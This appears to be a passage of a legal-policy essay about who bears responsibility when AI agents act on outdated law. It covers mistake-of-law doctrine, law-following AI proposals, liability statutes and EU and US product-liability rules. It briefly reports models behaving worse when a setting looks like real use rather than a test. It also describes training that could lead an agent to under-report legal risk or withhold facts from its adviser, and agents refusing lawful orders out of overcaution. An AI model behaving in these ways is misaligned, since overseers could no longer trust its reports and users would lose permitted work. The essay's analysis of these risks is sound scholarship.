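O'Keefe and colleagues describe a law-following agent as one that avoids actions it believes would violate the law. The shop's agent could fit that description while selling the banned product. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and refuse lawful orders because it has not learned that a ban was lifted. The proposal therefore needs a rule for honest mistakes, but they leave open how to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation of the law.

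### Whether an agent can believe something about the law

An AI agent can make a mistake of law in its own right only if it can have beliefs. Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed two ways of deciding whether it can. Realists ask what mental state a subject actually has, while interpretivists attribute to it the mental state that best explains and predicts its behaviour. In a poll, participants split evenly between the two approaches for humans. For AI systems, most preferred some form of interpretivism, although many remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI at all.

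An interpretivist could test the shop's agent by showing it the new ban. If it stops selling the product, the best explanation is that it had mistakenly treated the sale as legal. If it keeps selling, it was indifferent to the law, and its outdated knowledge doesn't explain the sale. A realist would want to know whether the agent's behaviour came from a real belief, and may conclude that there was no mistake to excuse. Courts would find the interpretivist approach much easier to use because it relies on evidence they can obtain.

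O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts already infer people's states of mind from outward evidence. For an AI agent, that evidence could include its instructions, the information it received and the reasoning it wrote before acting. If the agent noted the ban in its log and then sold the product, that would be strong evidence that it knew about the ban. The absence of such a note would prove less, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

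They also suggest that the law could leave out the mental element. An agent would commit a modified version of an offence if it did the forbidden act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This test might be more lenient than it sounds. If the agent had no information about the ban or any danger from the product, a reasonable person with the same information would have sold it too, so the agent's ignorance would excuse it even where the law would not excuse a human seller for the same ignorance.

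### Objections to law-following AI

Some workshop participants worried that calling the agent an actor would draw attention away from the companies that build it. O'Keefe and colleagues, who had anticipated this objection, argue that developers and principals are creating and directing a new kind of actor and should have a duty to make sure it follows the law. They add that without duties for agents, a principal could escape obligations that would apply if he used a human.

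Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, supports the idea of a legal actor, but her version makes the worry more serious. Her best models are Spanish investment funds, Spanish communities of flat owners and British authorised unit trusts, which all have duties without being legal persons. The most useful of these have their own tax identity and separate assets, answer claims in their own name and need a regulator's approval. An agent set up this way could pay fines or damages from a fund reserved for it.

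However, one of her five criteria is that the people connected with the entity are not automatically liable. If the landlord's agent had such a fund, the tenant might not be able to recover more than it contained. O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose changing the existing liability rules, so in their version the landlord would be as responsible as before.

Other participants objected that agents would have duties but no defences. They argued that to judge fairly whether an agent had broken the law, a court might have to give it some rights, such as a lawyer, an appeal and the ability to raise a defence. Lawfare largely concedes this but maintains that agents could still have far fewer rights than people. Mistake of law would be one of the first defences to consider. If an agent consulted an official database that showed a repealed text, it would be odd to treat it more harshly than a person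 who did the same. The defence would also protect the businesses and users who depend on the agent, because a finding against it could lead a regulator to shut it down. Their interests may justify the defence even if fairness to the software is not a strong reason for it.

Hernandez Delgado's main doubt is whether anyone can make an agent obey the law reliably. She cites an experiment in which five of 25 models produced harmful output more readily when the setting looked like real use than when it looked like an evaluation. She calls this kind of behaviour "performative compliance" and warns that law-following AI could become a liability tool that rewards companies for agents that only seem lawful.

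An outdated-law error is a different kind of failure because it can arise without any change in the agent. The shop's agent could honestly pass a legal test the day before the ban took effect and fail the same test, with updated answers, the day after. Hernandez Delgado recommends repeated testing, including after changes to an agent's tools or surroundings. This would catch outdated-law errors only if someone kept the test questions current and retested the agent whenever the law changed.

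She also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may exploit loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to make the contested moral judgements that focusing on law was meant to avoid. Neither approach would have helped the tenant, because the old rule about signatures was clear and had a purpose.

A developer can build a law-following agent without resolving these questions. Kolt and colleagues, including O'Keefe, suggest designing AI systems to follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, whether or not those rules legally bind the system. They also propose regularly updated legal databases that an agent can consult while it works, to help it apply the right jurisdiction's law. They stress that such design doesn't replace regulating developers and deployers.

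### Standards of care that don't depend on belief

Civil courts often avoid questions about belief by asking how a reasonable person would have behaved. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin favour objective standards for AI because they think AI systems have no intentions. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Ayres and Balkin's principle that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. If the tenant claimed compensation, a court applying this principle would ask whether a careful human assistant would have known about a seven-week-old amendment. The court should expect more from a property manager than from someone who lets out a single flat.

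According to Lawfare, Mihailis Diamantis proposes treating an AI as unreasonable if it causes injury at a higher rate than people and AI systems combined when doing the same kind of thing. Suppose people write 800,000 replies to tenants and get 2% wrong, while AI agents write 200,000 and get 1% wrong. Together they make 18,000 errors in a million replies, a rate of 1.8%. If every error causes an injury, an agent with an error rate of 1.9% would fail the test even though it does better than the average person. The standard would become stricter as better agents took over more of the work.

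This would give developers and deployers a reason to keep improving their agents, but nobody has figures on errors caused by outdated law. The test is also based on an agent's overall record, so a tenant who receives an obviously wrong letter from a generally reliable agent might have no negligence claim based on the agent's conduct.

Karni Chagal-Feferkorn would examine both the agent and its developer. The more reasonably the agent behaved, the less care the developer would owe. This approach seems hard to apply to outdated law. An agent may reason well from a repealed statute, and it may have used that statute because the developer gave it no way to find the current one.

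Jurors may also apply a reasonableness standard differently than scholars expect. Research described in Lawfare found that people judging whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution care more about how common the precaution is than about its cost and effectiveness. If few landlords use an agent with date-filtered retrieval, a jury might excuse a landlord who didn't, even if it would have been cheap and prevented the error.

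Under any of these standards, the landlord's mistake of law matters only in deciding whether he or his manager took enough care.

### Statutes that bar blaming the AI

Some legislatures have ruled out the answer that the mistake is the AI's own. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault.

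Utah passed a similar rule for consumer-protection law in 2024. A business has no defence merely because generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act. Under Utah's criminal code, a person can also be guilty of an offence committed with the aid of generative AI.

These statutes don't change the defense of mistake of law. If a ban punishes only willful violations, a shopkeeper could still defend himself by saying that he had never heard of it. Under an ordinary ban, his ignorance wouldn't help him with or without the statute. But in cases the statutes cover, he can't escape liability by treating the agent as a separate wrongdoer. A legislature that adopted law-following AI would therefore have to make clear that an agent's own duties don't reduce anyone else's.

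If the tenant's case arose in California and he claimed compensation, the landlord could not defend himself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The landlord could argue that he had no reason to expect the error, though this would be hard to argue if he had read the developer's notice about the model's knowledge cutoff. If a property manager ran the agent, the tenant could sue both the manager and the landlord. Neither could blame the software, but each could argue that the other should have noticed the change in the law.

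## Arguments for and against excusing ignorance of the law, applied to AI agents

A defendant who can't blame his software can still plead that he didn't know the law, but most courts will refuse to excuse him. The usual reasons for refusing predate computers, and some depend on facts about people that aren't true of software. For example, a court can't go back and test what a shopkeeper knew on a past date, but it may be able to run something like that test on a model.

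### Proving what a defendant knew

John Selden, a seventeenth-century English lawyer, thought ignorance of the law was an excuse that everyone would plead and that "no man can tell how to confute". John Austin, a nineteenth-century English legal philosopher, held that a wrong requires either intention or some kind of carelessness, so in principle a person who could not have known the law should go free. He kept the rule that ignorance is no excuse only because, like Selden, he saw a problem of evidence. A court would have to establish whether the defendant was ignorant of the law and, if so, whether he could have avoided it. Austin called these "insoluble questions of fact" and thought they would bring the courts to a halt.

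Both questions are easier to answer for an AI agent. The shop's agent may have a log of the order, the pages it retrieved and the steps it took. An expert could load the same model, give it the same input and ask whether the sale is legal. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the expert would repeat this perhaps a hundred times and report how often the answer followed the old rule. The agent's settings would show whether it had a working search tool, which is strong evidence of whether its ignorance was avoidable.

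This evidence has gaps. The developer may have retired the model by the time of the trial. Web pages change, so nobody may be able to reproduce a search. The deployer usually controls the logs. A replay can also mislead, because asking a model about a law can bring out knowledge it didn't use unprompted, as in the Chinese Civil Code experiments.

The larger limitation is that a replay shows what the agent had learned, but the defendant is the shopkeeper. He may have read about the ban in a trade magazine, which no log would record. Austin's argument is therefore much weaker when applied to agents, though it still applies to their owners almost as strongly as before.

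Roman law let certain classes of people, such as soldiers and the young, plead ignorance of some rules. According to Austin, it made these exceptions because it presumed their ignorance was inevitable. A legislature could similarly presume that a model without search doesn't contain laws passed after its knowledge cutoff. Courts then wouldn't have to replay the model, though they would still have to ask about the owner.

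### Whether an excuse would reward ignorance

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, answered Austin in *The Criminal Law*, a lecture he published in 1881. He wrote that if justice requires a court to establish a fact, difficulty is no reason for refusing to try, and that the court could always make the defendant prove his ignorance. But Holmes thought that ignorance should not excuse anyone even if it could be directly observed, because an excuse would "encourage ignorance" of rules that the legislature wants people to know and obey. He admitted that some defendants could not have known the law, and thought it right to sacrifice them to the general good.

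His argument is stronger for AI agents than for people in one respect. A person can avoid reading the news, but he can't decide in advance exactly how much law he will know, as a deployer can for its agent. The deployer chooses between a newer and an older model, decides whether to pay for retrieval, and can limit which websites the agent may open. The developer chooses the training data and the tools it offers. If the agent's ignorance excused the company, the company would have a legal incentive to make each of these choices in a way that left the agent knowing less law.

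The threat of punishment also deters only those who can respond to it. A fine imposed after the sale doesn't change the parameters of the model that made the sale. It can only influence the people who select, train and configure agents, so Holmes's reasoning supports refusing them the excuse but hardly applies to the agent itself.

Holmes also considered the idea that the law gives two commands, one to obey it and another to find out what it is. He rejected this as an explanation of the strict rule, because failing to find out the law is a far smaller wrong than robbery, for example, yet the law still punishes a robber who didn't know it for robbery. This is a good objection, and it suggests a different solution for agents. A legislature that wants deployers to keep their agents' legal knowledge current could make failing to do so a separate, lesser offence, instead of relying on the penalty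 for whatever the agent does wrong.

Kahan (1997) argues in *Ignorance of Law Is an Excuse* that Holmes was mistaken about the incentives. A court that excuses only reasonable mistakes rewards someone who tried to learn the law, but doesn't excuse someone who avoided learning it, because his mistake wasn't reasonable. Under the strict rule, a person can pay for research, follow it and still go to prison if a court disagrees with the result, which makes research less valuable to him.

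Kahan illustrates this with a person who would gain 40 from an act but believes that it is illegal and that the expected penalty is 100. He therefore doesn't do it. Research would cost him 5. It has a 50% chance of persuading him that the act is legal, and if it does, there is an 80% chance that the conclusion is right. The value of the research depends on the rule:

- **Reasonable mistakes excused:** 0.5 × 40 − 5 = 15
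- **No excuse:** 0.5 × (40 − 0.2 × 100) − 5 = 5

Kahan's figure for the second case is −5 because he subtracts the whole risk of punishment, although the person acts only half the time. With this corrected, research still has a positive value under the strict rule, but only a third as much, and it stops being worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 150. The effect he describes is in the same direction, but weaker than he thought.

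### Whether defendants could rewrite the law

The American legal scholar Jerome Hall argued that the law would lose its objective meaning if a defendant's own reading of it could excuse him. This argument doesn't depend on evidence or incentives. As the textbook section *§ 13.01 General Principles* summarizes him, laws are unavoidably vague and people can argue about their meaning forever, so courts and other officials have to settle it. In the passage that *United States v. Barker* quotes, he says there is a "basic incompatibility" between holding that the law is what officials declare and holding that it is what defendants or their lawyers believed.

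*Barker* was a 1976 appeal by two men who had helped burgle a psychiatrist's office, believing that the White House official who recruited them had the authority to order it. The opinion answers Hall by distinguishing a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which spares a person punishment for an unlawful act because he did not freely choose to do wrong. Excusing someone therefore does not change the meaning that officials gave the law.

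That reply seems right, and Hall's argument fits outdated law badly in any case. Marrero, the prison guard with the pistol, disputed what New York's statute meant, while the shopkeeper agrees that the ban covers his product and says only that he hadn't heard of it.

The practical version of Hall's worry deserves more attention. One person's ignorance affects what that person does, but a single model may work for a hundred thousand shops. If its ignorance excused all of them, the ban would have little effect on those shops until the developer released a new model, so a private company would in practice decide when the statute began to apply. Justice Livingston accepted something similar for the embargo, which he thought began to bind in each port when the news arrived. But that date depended on how fast a ship could carry the news, not on a company's decision.

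### The argument about loopholes

Kahan argues that courts refuse the excuse to make it dangerous to search criminal statutes for loopholes. These statutes never cover everything that is immoral, and people who study them closely can find the gaps. Someone who suspects that a harmful act may be technically legal is then safe only if they don't do it.

His main example is Cleora Olive King, whom Minnesota police found with the stimulant phentermine. The day before prosecutors charged her, the state legislature passed an act that would add phentermine to the state's list of controlled substances three months later. Legislators had not noticed that the drug was already on the list. Minnesota law automatically included any substance that federal law controlled, and federal law had covered phentermine for more than a year. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld her conviction in 1977.

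Kahan thinks the woman knew the drug was illicit, since she had hidden it in her underwear. An AI agent that retrieved the latest Minnesota act and applied its effective date correctly would still have wrongly concluded that possession was legal for another three months. To avoid this mistake, it would have needed to search federal law as well, which even the legislature had failed to do.

Kahan's argument is stronger when principals use agents to look for loopholes. His calculation about research also applies to these searches, and an agent could bring the cost of each one close to zero. A drug maker could have an agent examine thousands of chemical variants in a day. If courts excused reasonable mistakes, he would profit from real loopholes and also from ones he reasonably but wrongly believed existed. Under the strict rule, a 20% risk of being wrong still deters him when the penalty exceeds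 200, even if searching is free, because the expected penalty is then more than the 40 he stands to gain.

But the landlord's agent and the shop's agent weren't looking for gaps in the law, and Kahan's account supports an excuse in many cases like theirs. He points out that courts are more willing to accept a mistake of law when the conduct is wrong only because it is illegal, as with unreported campaign donations or using a CB radio without a licence. A good person can't work out such duties from morality, so breaking them is little evidence of bad character. On this view, Cheek's case was decided as it was because tax duties are complicated and have no moral counterpart. Kahan admits that courts apply the distinction unevenly.

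Most outdated-law errors probably fall on the more excusable side of this line, because amendments often concern deadlines, thresholds, forms and lists of products. Neither a person nor a model trained on human writing could know by moral instinct that a tenant's objection needed a signature in December but not in January. How excusable the shop's error is depends on why the legislature banned the product. If it was a toy that several children had choked on, a decent shopkeeper might have stopped selling it before the law required it.

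*Kahan on Mistakes*, a reply to the essay, objects that Kahan overlooked how long the same moral outlook has governed mistakes of fact. This matters in the shopkeeper's case because his ignorance of the ban came from a mistaken belief about a product he had bought. A court that judges character would ask of both mistakes whether he had been indifferent to the people his shop might harm.

### A fair chance to know

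According to Guerrero (2015), in *Unexcused Reasonable Mistakes*, many writers think that someone who made a reasonable mistake about the law should be able to plead it as a defence, and few defend the opposite view. The philosopher Douglas Husak argued in a 2016 book that a person who breaks the law unknowingly usually deserves less blame than one who does so knowingly. *Normative Ignorance* (2022) argues for excusing people who had no reasonable opportunity to learn the law, and connects this with the insanity defence, which can excuse people whose illness kept them from knowing that what they did was wrong.

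Others accept some excuses but want to keep them narrow. *Excusing Mistakes of Law* rejects the saying that ignorance of the law is no excuse, since courts sometimes excuse such ignorance and should. But it argues that mistakes of law should excuse less readily than mistakes of fact.

A second argument is that a state that expects people to know its criminal law must take steps to make that law known, as Andrew Ashworth, an English criminal lawyer, argued in 2011. The lecture *Ignorance of the law* (2018) similarly attributes people's legal ignorance mainly to defective institutions. Antonio Lamer, a Canadian chief justice, drew the opposite lesson, saying that refusing the excuse "encourages government to publicize enactments" (quoted in *Guidance, Culpability, and Mistake of Law*). This seems doubtful, because a government that can convict people whether or not they had heard of a law has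 less reason to publicize it than one that might lose the case.

No court punishes an AI model, so the fairness argument for excusing ignorance of the law applies only to the people who might be treated unfairly because they relied on one. If fairness to the model counted, a model without retrieval would have a perfect excuse for missing a recent law. The people who relied on it differ a great deal in their chances of knowing the law.

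A pensioner whose bank provides an agent to pay her household bills and file her forms didn't choose the model and can't see whether its search tool works. If the agent misses a new registration duty that applies to her, she can fairly claim that she did what a sensible person would do. She would be no more to blame if the agent had found the duty and failed to mention it. The same argument hardly helps the bank, which has lawyers, knows the knowledge cutoff and decided which databases to buy. The shopkeeper falls between them. He could have read the law of his own trade, but he bought the agent partly so that he wouldn't have to do everything himself.

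The state's duty to give notice of the law may also change when people use agents. A government has a better case for refusing the excuse if it publishes current, dated law in a form that software can read. If it publishes only scanned amendments, a court could reasonably count that in the defendant's favor, at least in sentencing.

People who obey the law have a claim to fairness too. A rival shop that paid a lawyer to watch for new bans could legitimately complain if the shopkeeper, who had avoided that expense, kept his profits from the sales. The law could excuse him from punishment and still require him to give up those profits.

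### Wilful blindness and the disabled search tool

Some people don't know something because they deliberately avoided finding out. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), Charles Jewell had declined to buy marijuana from a man in a bar in northern Mexico but accepted the man's offer of $100 to drive a car into the United States. Customs officers found marijuana in a compartment that Jewell had noticed but not inspected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing it into the country. The court held that someone acts knowingly if he is aware of a high probability that a fact exists, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. Judges now call the jury instruction based on this decision the "ostrich instruction".

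Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, dissented because the trial judge had left out parts of that test. The judge had not told the jury that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability, or that an actual belief in his innocence would clear him, and these two parts matter most to a deployer.

Suppose the shopkeeper turned off his agent's search tool to save $40 a month. Like Jewell, he could easily have looked and didn't. But Jewell was suspicious about one particular car, while the shopkeeper knew only that laws sometimes change. Everyone knows that, so if it counted as awareness of a high probability, nearly every ignorant defendant would be wilfully blind. The shopkeeper also had a different motive. He wanted to save money, and would gladly have had the information if it were free.

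His case would be closer to Jewell if a supplier warned him of a coming ban on this product and he left search off to avoid seeing the date. It would also be closer if the agent displayed a message that the product's legal status might have changed and asked permission to check, and he switched off such messages. In both cases he suspects something specific and avoids confirming it, and the agent's log would probably prove this.

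*Jewell* concerned deliberate ignorance of a fact, the contents of a car. Deliberate ignorance of the law would make no difference under an ordinary ban, which applies whether or not the violator knew about it. But if a ban covers only willful violations, a court could treat the shopkeeper's deliberate avoidance as knowledge of the prohibition.

A large deployer that turns off search across a million agents is harder to classify. It may know from tests that retrieval roughly doubled one model's accuracy on recently amended law, so it can be practically certain that some of its agents will break some rule, though it doesn't know which. Recklessness seems a better description than wilful blindness, because the company consciously accepted a risk but didn't avoid learning a particular fact. Recklessness is enough to convict for some offences, but most wilfulness offences require more.

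### Recognizing doubt without rewarding ignorance

The same problem arises inside a law-following agent of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because something has to prompt the agent to consider the law. O'Keefe had listed this as an open problem in *Law-Following AI 1*, an April 2022 post, where he wrote that agents would have to recognize when they face legal uncertainty, "especially in a way that does not ...".

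The post sketches how such an agent might decide whether to act. It doesn't carry out clearly illegal actions. If an action may be illegal, the agent gives all the relevant information to a "Counselor", which could be a lawyer or another AI system, and weighs the expected legal consequences against the benefit to its principal. It carries out all other actions. O'Keefe did not want the agent to avoid every legal risk, since it would then be too cautious to be useful.

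This design has a weakness when the agent's knowledge of the law is outdated. The sale looks plainly legal to the shop's agent, so it would go straight to the last step without consulting anyone.

Training could make this worse. If a developer lowers an agent's score whenever it goes ahead with something it has described as possibly illegal, training can raise the score by making the agent stop more often or describe fewer actions as possibly illegal. Training may well favour the second change because it doesn't leave more tasks unfinished. O'Keefe also warned that an agent seeking a favourable opinion might withhold what it knows from the Counselor.

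A better method would grade the agent against the law in force, regardless of any doubts it had expressed. The agent would then be penalized as much for missing a change in the law as for ignoring a warning. The test cases would have to include laws passed after the model's cutoff, so that the agent could score well only by looking up the current law.

An agent can also have reason to doubt its knowledge of the law without any hint that a particular rule has changed. It has access to today's date and usually to its own stated cutoff. If the two are a year apart and the task involves tax thresholds, there is a good chance that a threshold has changed. In the Chinese experiments, a short reminder about timing improved most models' choice of law, so telling agents to compare the dates before acting might help, although nobody has shown that this works for agents doing ordinary jobs.

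### Three rules compared

When an agent acts on outdated law, legislatures and courts could treat its deployer in at least three ways. They could refuse any excuse, or they could excuse a deployer that had reasonably checked current law. They could also require the agent to stop and ask a person when it is unsure, and punish the deployer only if the agent failed to do so.

An invented example shows how the incentives differ. A deployer's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year, of which 100 depend on a recent change in the law. Working from memory, it gets 60 of these wrong. Looking up the law costs $0.20 per task, or $2,000 for all 10,000, and reduces the errors to 15. Each error does $200 of harm, and the fine is also $200. Without looking anything up, the agent is unsure about 300 tasks, which include 20 of the 60 errors. Asking a person about those 300 costs $10 per task, or $3,000, and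 prevents the 20 errors.

The table shows what a deployer would do if it cared only about its own costs, first if every punishable error led to a fine and then if only one in five did. Under the first two rules, the deployer chooses whether to look up the law, and under the third, it chooses whether to let the agent ask.

| Rule | Every error fined | Errors | One in five fined | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
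| No excuse | Looks up the law ($5,000) | 15 | Relies on memory ($2,400) | 60 |
| Excuse after checking | Looks up the law ($2,000) | 15 | Looks up the law ($2,000) | 15 |
| Stop and ask when unsure | Asks ($3,000) | 40 | Goes ahead ($800) | 60 |

With full enforcement, the first two rules lead to the same number of errors, but the strict rule has an advantage because the deployer still pays for the remaining 15 errors and has a reason to prevent them. A $1,000 service that sends alerts about new laws and cuts the errors from 15 to 5 would save the deployer $2,000 in fines. Under the second rule, the deployer would buy the service only if courts came to regard it as part of a reasonable check.

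Weak enforcement reverses the comparison. Under the strict rule, looking up the law would cost the deployer $2,600, counting the remaining fines, while relying on memory would cost $2,400. The excuse makes looking up the law less expensive than relying on memory, because a deployer that checks no longer risks a fine. This is Kahan's point about research, and weak enforcement is probably the more realistic case, since so few outdated-law errors come to light. A legislature could restore the incentive to check under the strict rule by raising the fine to $1,000, but the few deployers caught, including some that had checked carefully, would then pay five times the harm they had done.

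The third rule does worst here because it depends on the agent's own doubt, and the agent made the 40 remaining errors with confidence. A deployer could save the $3,000 as well by choosing an agent that is rarely unsure, and would then cause 60 errors and pay no fines. A duty to stop avoids this only if the law specifies when the agent must stop, whether or not it is unsure. For example, the law could require a check whenever the agent is about to do something irreversible in a regulated trade and its information is more than a month old.

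Stopping to ask has drawbacks that the example leaves out. A customer may go elsewhere while the agent waits for an answer, and a shopkeeper who receives 300 questions a year, nearly all of them needless, will start approving them without reading them. He might then be worse off legally than if the agent had never asked, because the log would be evidence that it had warned him.

All three rules also assume that people respond to them. *Accommodating Legal Ignorance* observes that legal rules have only a marginal effect on the search for legal information, because many people don't know enough law to notice the incentives. They also can't judge what advice is worth until they have paid for it. A small shopkeeper probably doesn't know which rule applies to him, but a company that runs agents for a million customers would know and would adjust its settings.

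The second rule therefore looks best for deployers, if courts base the standard of checking on what current tools can do and expect an agent to stop before serious, irreversible acts. The excuse should block only punishment, because the 15 remaining errors still do $3,000 of harm. If it also blocked claims for compensation, people like the tenant would bear that cost.

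## Statutes, contracts and product cases on keeping legal knowledge current

The rules compared so far affect the deployer, who decides whether an agent can search. Developers can do things most deployers can't, such as training a model on newer law or teaching it to notice when a task raises a legal question. No general rule in Europe or the United States seems to require them to do so. Several laws come close, but the strictest protect people mainly from physical harm, while an error based on outdated law usually costs somebody money.

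### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the manufacturer of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless. Member states must change their own law to implement the directive by 9 December 2026. Germany will meet that deadline, as *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the resulting act applies from 9 December. Austria is late, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament. An injured person can't normally sue a private company under a directive that the state has failed to implement, so an agent that relied only on the EU deadline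 would get Austrian law wrong.

The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A model that went on sale in June 2026 would therefore probably stay under the 1985 directive until its developer substantially modified it. That directive did not mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered any.

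The new one settles that question by treating software as a product, including an AI system that customers use only over the internet, and its developer as a manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling someone else's agent under its own brand is also a manufacturer.

The European Parliament and Council state in the directive's preamble that it "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale, but Article 11 removes this defence if the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and the updates were within the manufacturer's control. A developer may therefore stop updating a model, but then has to pay for any harm of the covered kinds that results from the missing update. A newer release doesn't by itself make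 the older version defective, so a model isn't defective merely because its successor reflects this year's law.

The directive's definition of a defect narrows the rule much further. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, not if it is merely unfit for its purpose. An agent that writes legally worthless letters is unfit for its purpose but not obviously unsafe.

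The directive also limits who can claim and for what. Only natural persons can claim, so a shop that is a company gets nothing. They can claim for these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized harm to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for professional purposes.

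Someone who suffers one of these can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages after an injury. But "pure economic loss", meaning lost money without any such damage, doesn't trigger liability, so the directive doesn't cover a fine, a lost contract or a disallowed tax deduction. ActuIA reads the directive the same way for agents that lose their users' money, and adds that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses themselves.

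The directive could still apply when the outdated rule is a safety rule. Llama 3.1 used old, less protective thresholds to answer a question about lead in factory workers' blood. If an agent used those thresholds to schedule health checks at such a factory and a worker fell ill, the worker would have suffered a personal injury and could argue that the agent lacked an update necessary to maintain safety. The article isn't limited to cybersecurity, although the preamble discusses missing updates mainly in that context.

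The developer's best reply would be that the mistake was in the information, because the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product and gives e-books and media files as examples. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

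That reply is stronger for a chatbot than for an agent. The preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits an agent that books the checks itself better than a program that tells a doctor when to book them. No court has yet decided the point, but if courts adopt this distinction, a developer would face more liability for a model that acts than for one that answers questions, even if both use the same outdated rule.

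Where the directive does apply, the developer can't contract out of it, and a warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. Publishing a knowledge cutoff would therefore not protect the developer from the worker's claim, although a court could reduce the worker's compensation if his own carelessness contributed to the harm. A court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the technology still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume one once the worker shows that it is likely.

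A developer that connects its agent to a legal database may also become responsible for the database. The directive treats a digital service as part of a product if the product can't perform one of its functions without that service, and the preamble's example is the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A feed of current statutes looks very similar. Leaving out the feed is also risky, because an agent without one is more likely to miss a safety rule, and the developer can be liable for that.

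The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the renewed calls for a law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are split over reviving such rules. For now, people who lose only money have to rely on contracts and national law.

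### Updates for consumers

An older EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, comes closer to requiring current legal knowledge. A business that supplies software or a digital service to a consumer must provide the updates needed to keep the product "in conformity". If the contract provides for continuous supply, this duty lasts as long as the contract does. A product conforms if it does what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect of that type of product, taking the supplier's public statements into account, so a product can fail to conform without being unsafe.

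A subscription advertised as an assistant for German tenancy law would probably fail this test if it applied last year's rule on signatures. A general-purpose assistant is a harder case because consumers can reasonably expect less of it on section 574b, especially if the developer publishes a knowledge cutoff and the assistant tells them to check. A line in the general terms isn't enough to lower the standard, because the supplier has to tell the consumer specifically that a feature falls short of the usual standard, and the consumer has to accept this separately.

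The remedies are modest. The consumer can first demand a repair, then a lower price or an end to the contract. Compensation for further losses depends on national law. The shopkeeper can't use these rules because he bought his agent for his business. The landlord might be able to, because a person who lets out a single flat often counts as a consumer in Germany.

### American warnings and bills

American product law generally judges a product as it was on the day of sale. On that approach, a model that knew the law when it was released doesn't become defective because a legislature acts later. Many states do recognize a duty to warn customers of dangers that the seller discovers after the sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which courts often follow, makes the duty depend on what a reasonable seller would do and lists four conditions:

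1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
2. It can identify the customers and can assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
4. The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

Developers can meet the third condition far more easily than a lawnmower maker can, because they can put a notice on the user's screen or in the agent's instructions. The first condition usually fails, since a missed tax change endangers neither people nor property. Even when all four conditions hold, the seller only has to give a warning. The restatement makes a seller liable over a recall only if the government orders one and the seller fails to carry it out with reasonable care, or if the seller undertakes one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

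It is also unclear what the warning would have to contain. A general notice that the model's knowledge ends in January is easy to give and may be enough. A warning about a particular ban would require the developer to follow every legislature whose laws its customers must obey. A developer that already did this could give the agent the new rule with little extra work, which would make the warning unnecessary.

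Some recent bills would give developers clearer duties. Senator Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, *S. 2937* (2025), in the US Senate in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* lists defective design and failure to warn among the grounds for suing a developer. According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask to be dismissed from a case if the developer is available and solvent, so developers would face more of the claims alone. The bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers, and its provisions on unconscionable limits on liability could restrict developers' current disclaimers. An Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), has similar grounds for suing developers.

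The RISE Act of 2025, also before the US Senate, would protect AI developers from civil claims over errors their products make when a "learned professional", such as a lawyer, uses them to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing each product's known limitations and failure modes, and keep them up to date. The protection doesn't cover recklessness, and a clause headed "Duty to update" can withdraw it from developers who fail to update the documents. A developer could fulfil that duty by stating accurately that its model doesn't cover recent law. This would help a lawyer who reads the documents, but not the landlord or the shopkeeper, whom the bill doesn't cover.

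Federal bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Even if Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, a court would still have to rely on general rules on design and warnings to derive a duty to keep legal knowledge current.

### Charts, mushrooms and a tenancy handbook

American courts have already had to decide whether information can be a defective product. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing everyone on board. The crew had used a chart by the publisher Jeppesen that showed the approach from above and from the side. The data were correct, but the two views appeared to share a scale when their scales were very different. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated the chart as a product and upheld the finding that it was defective.

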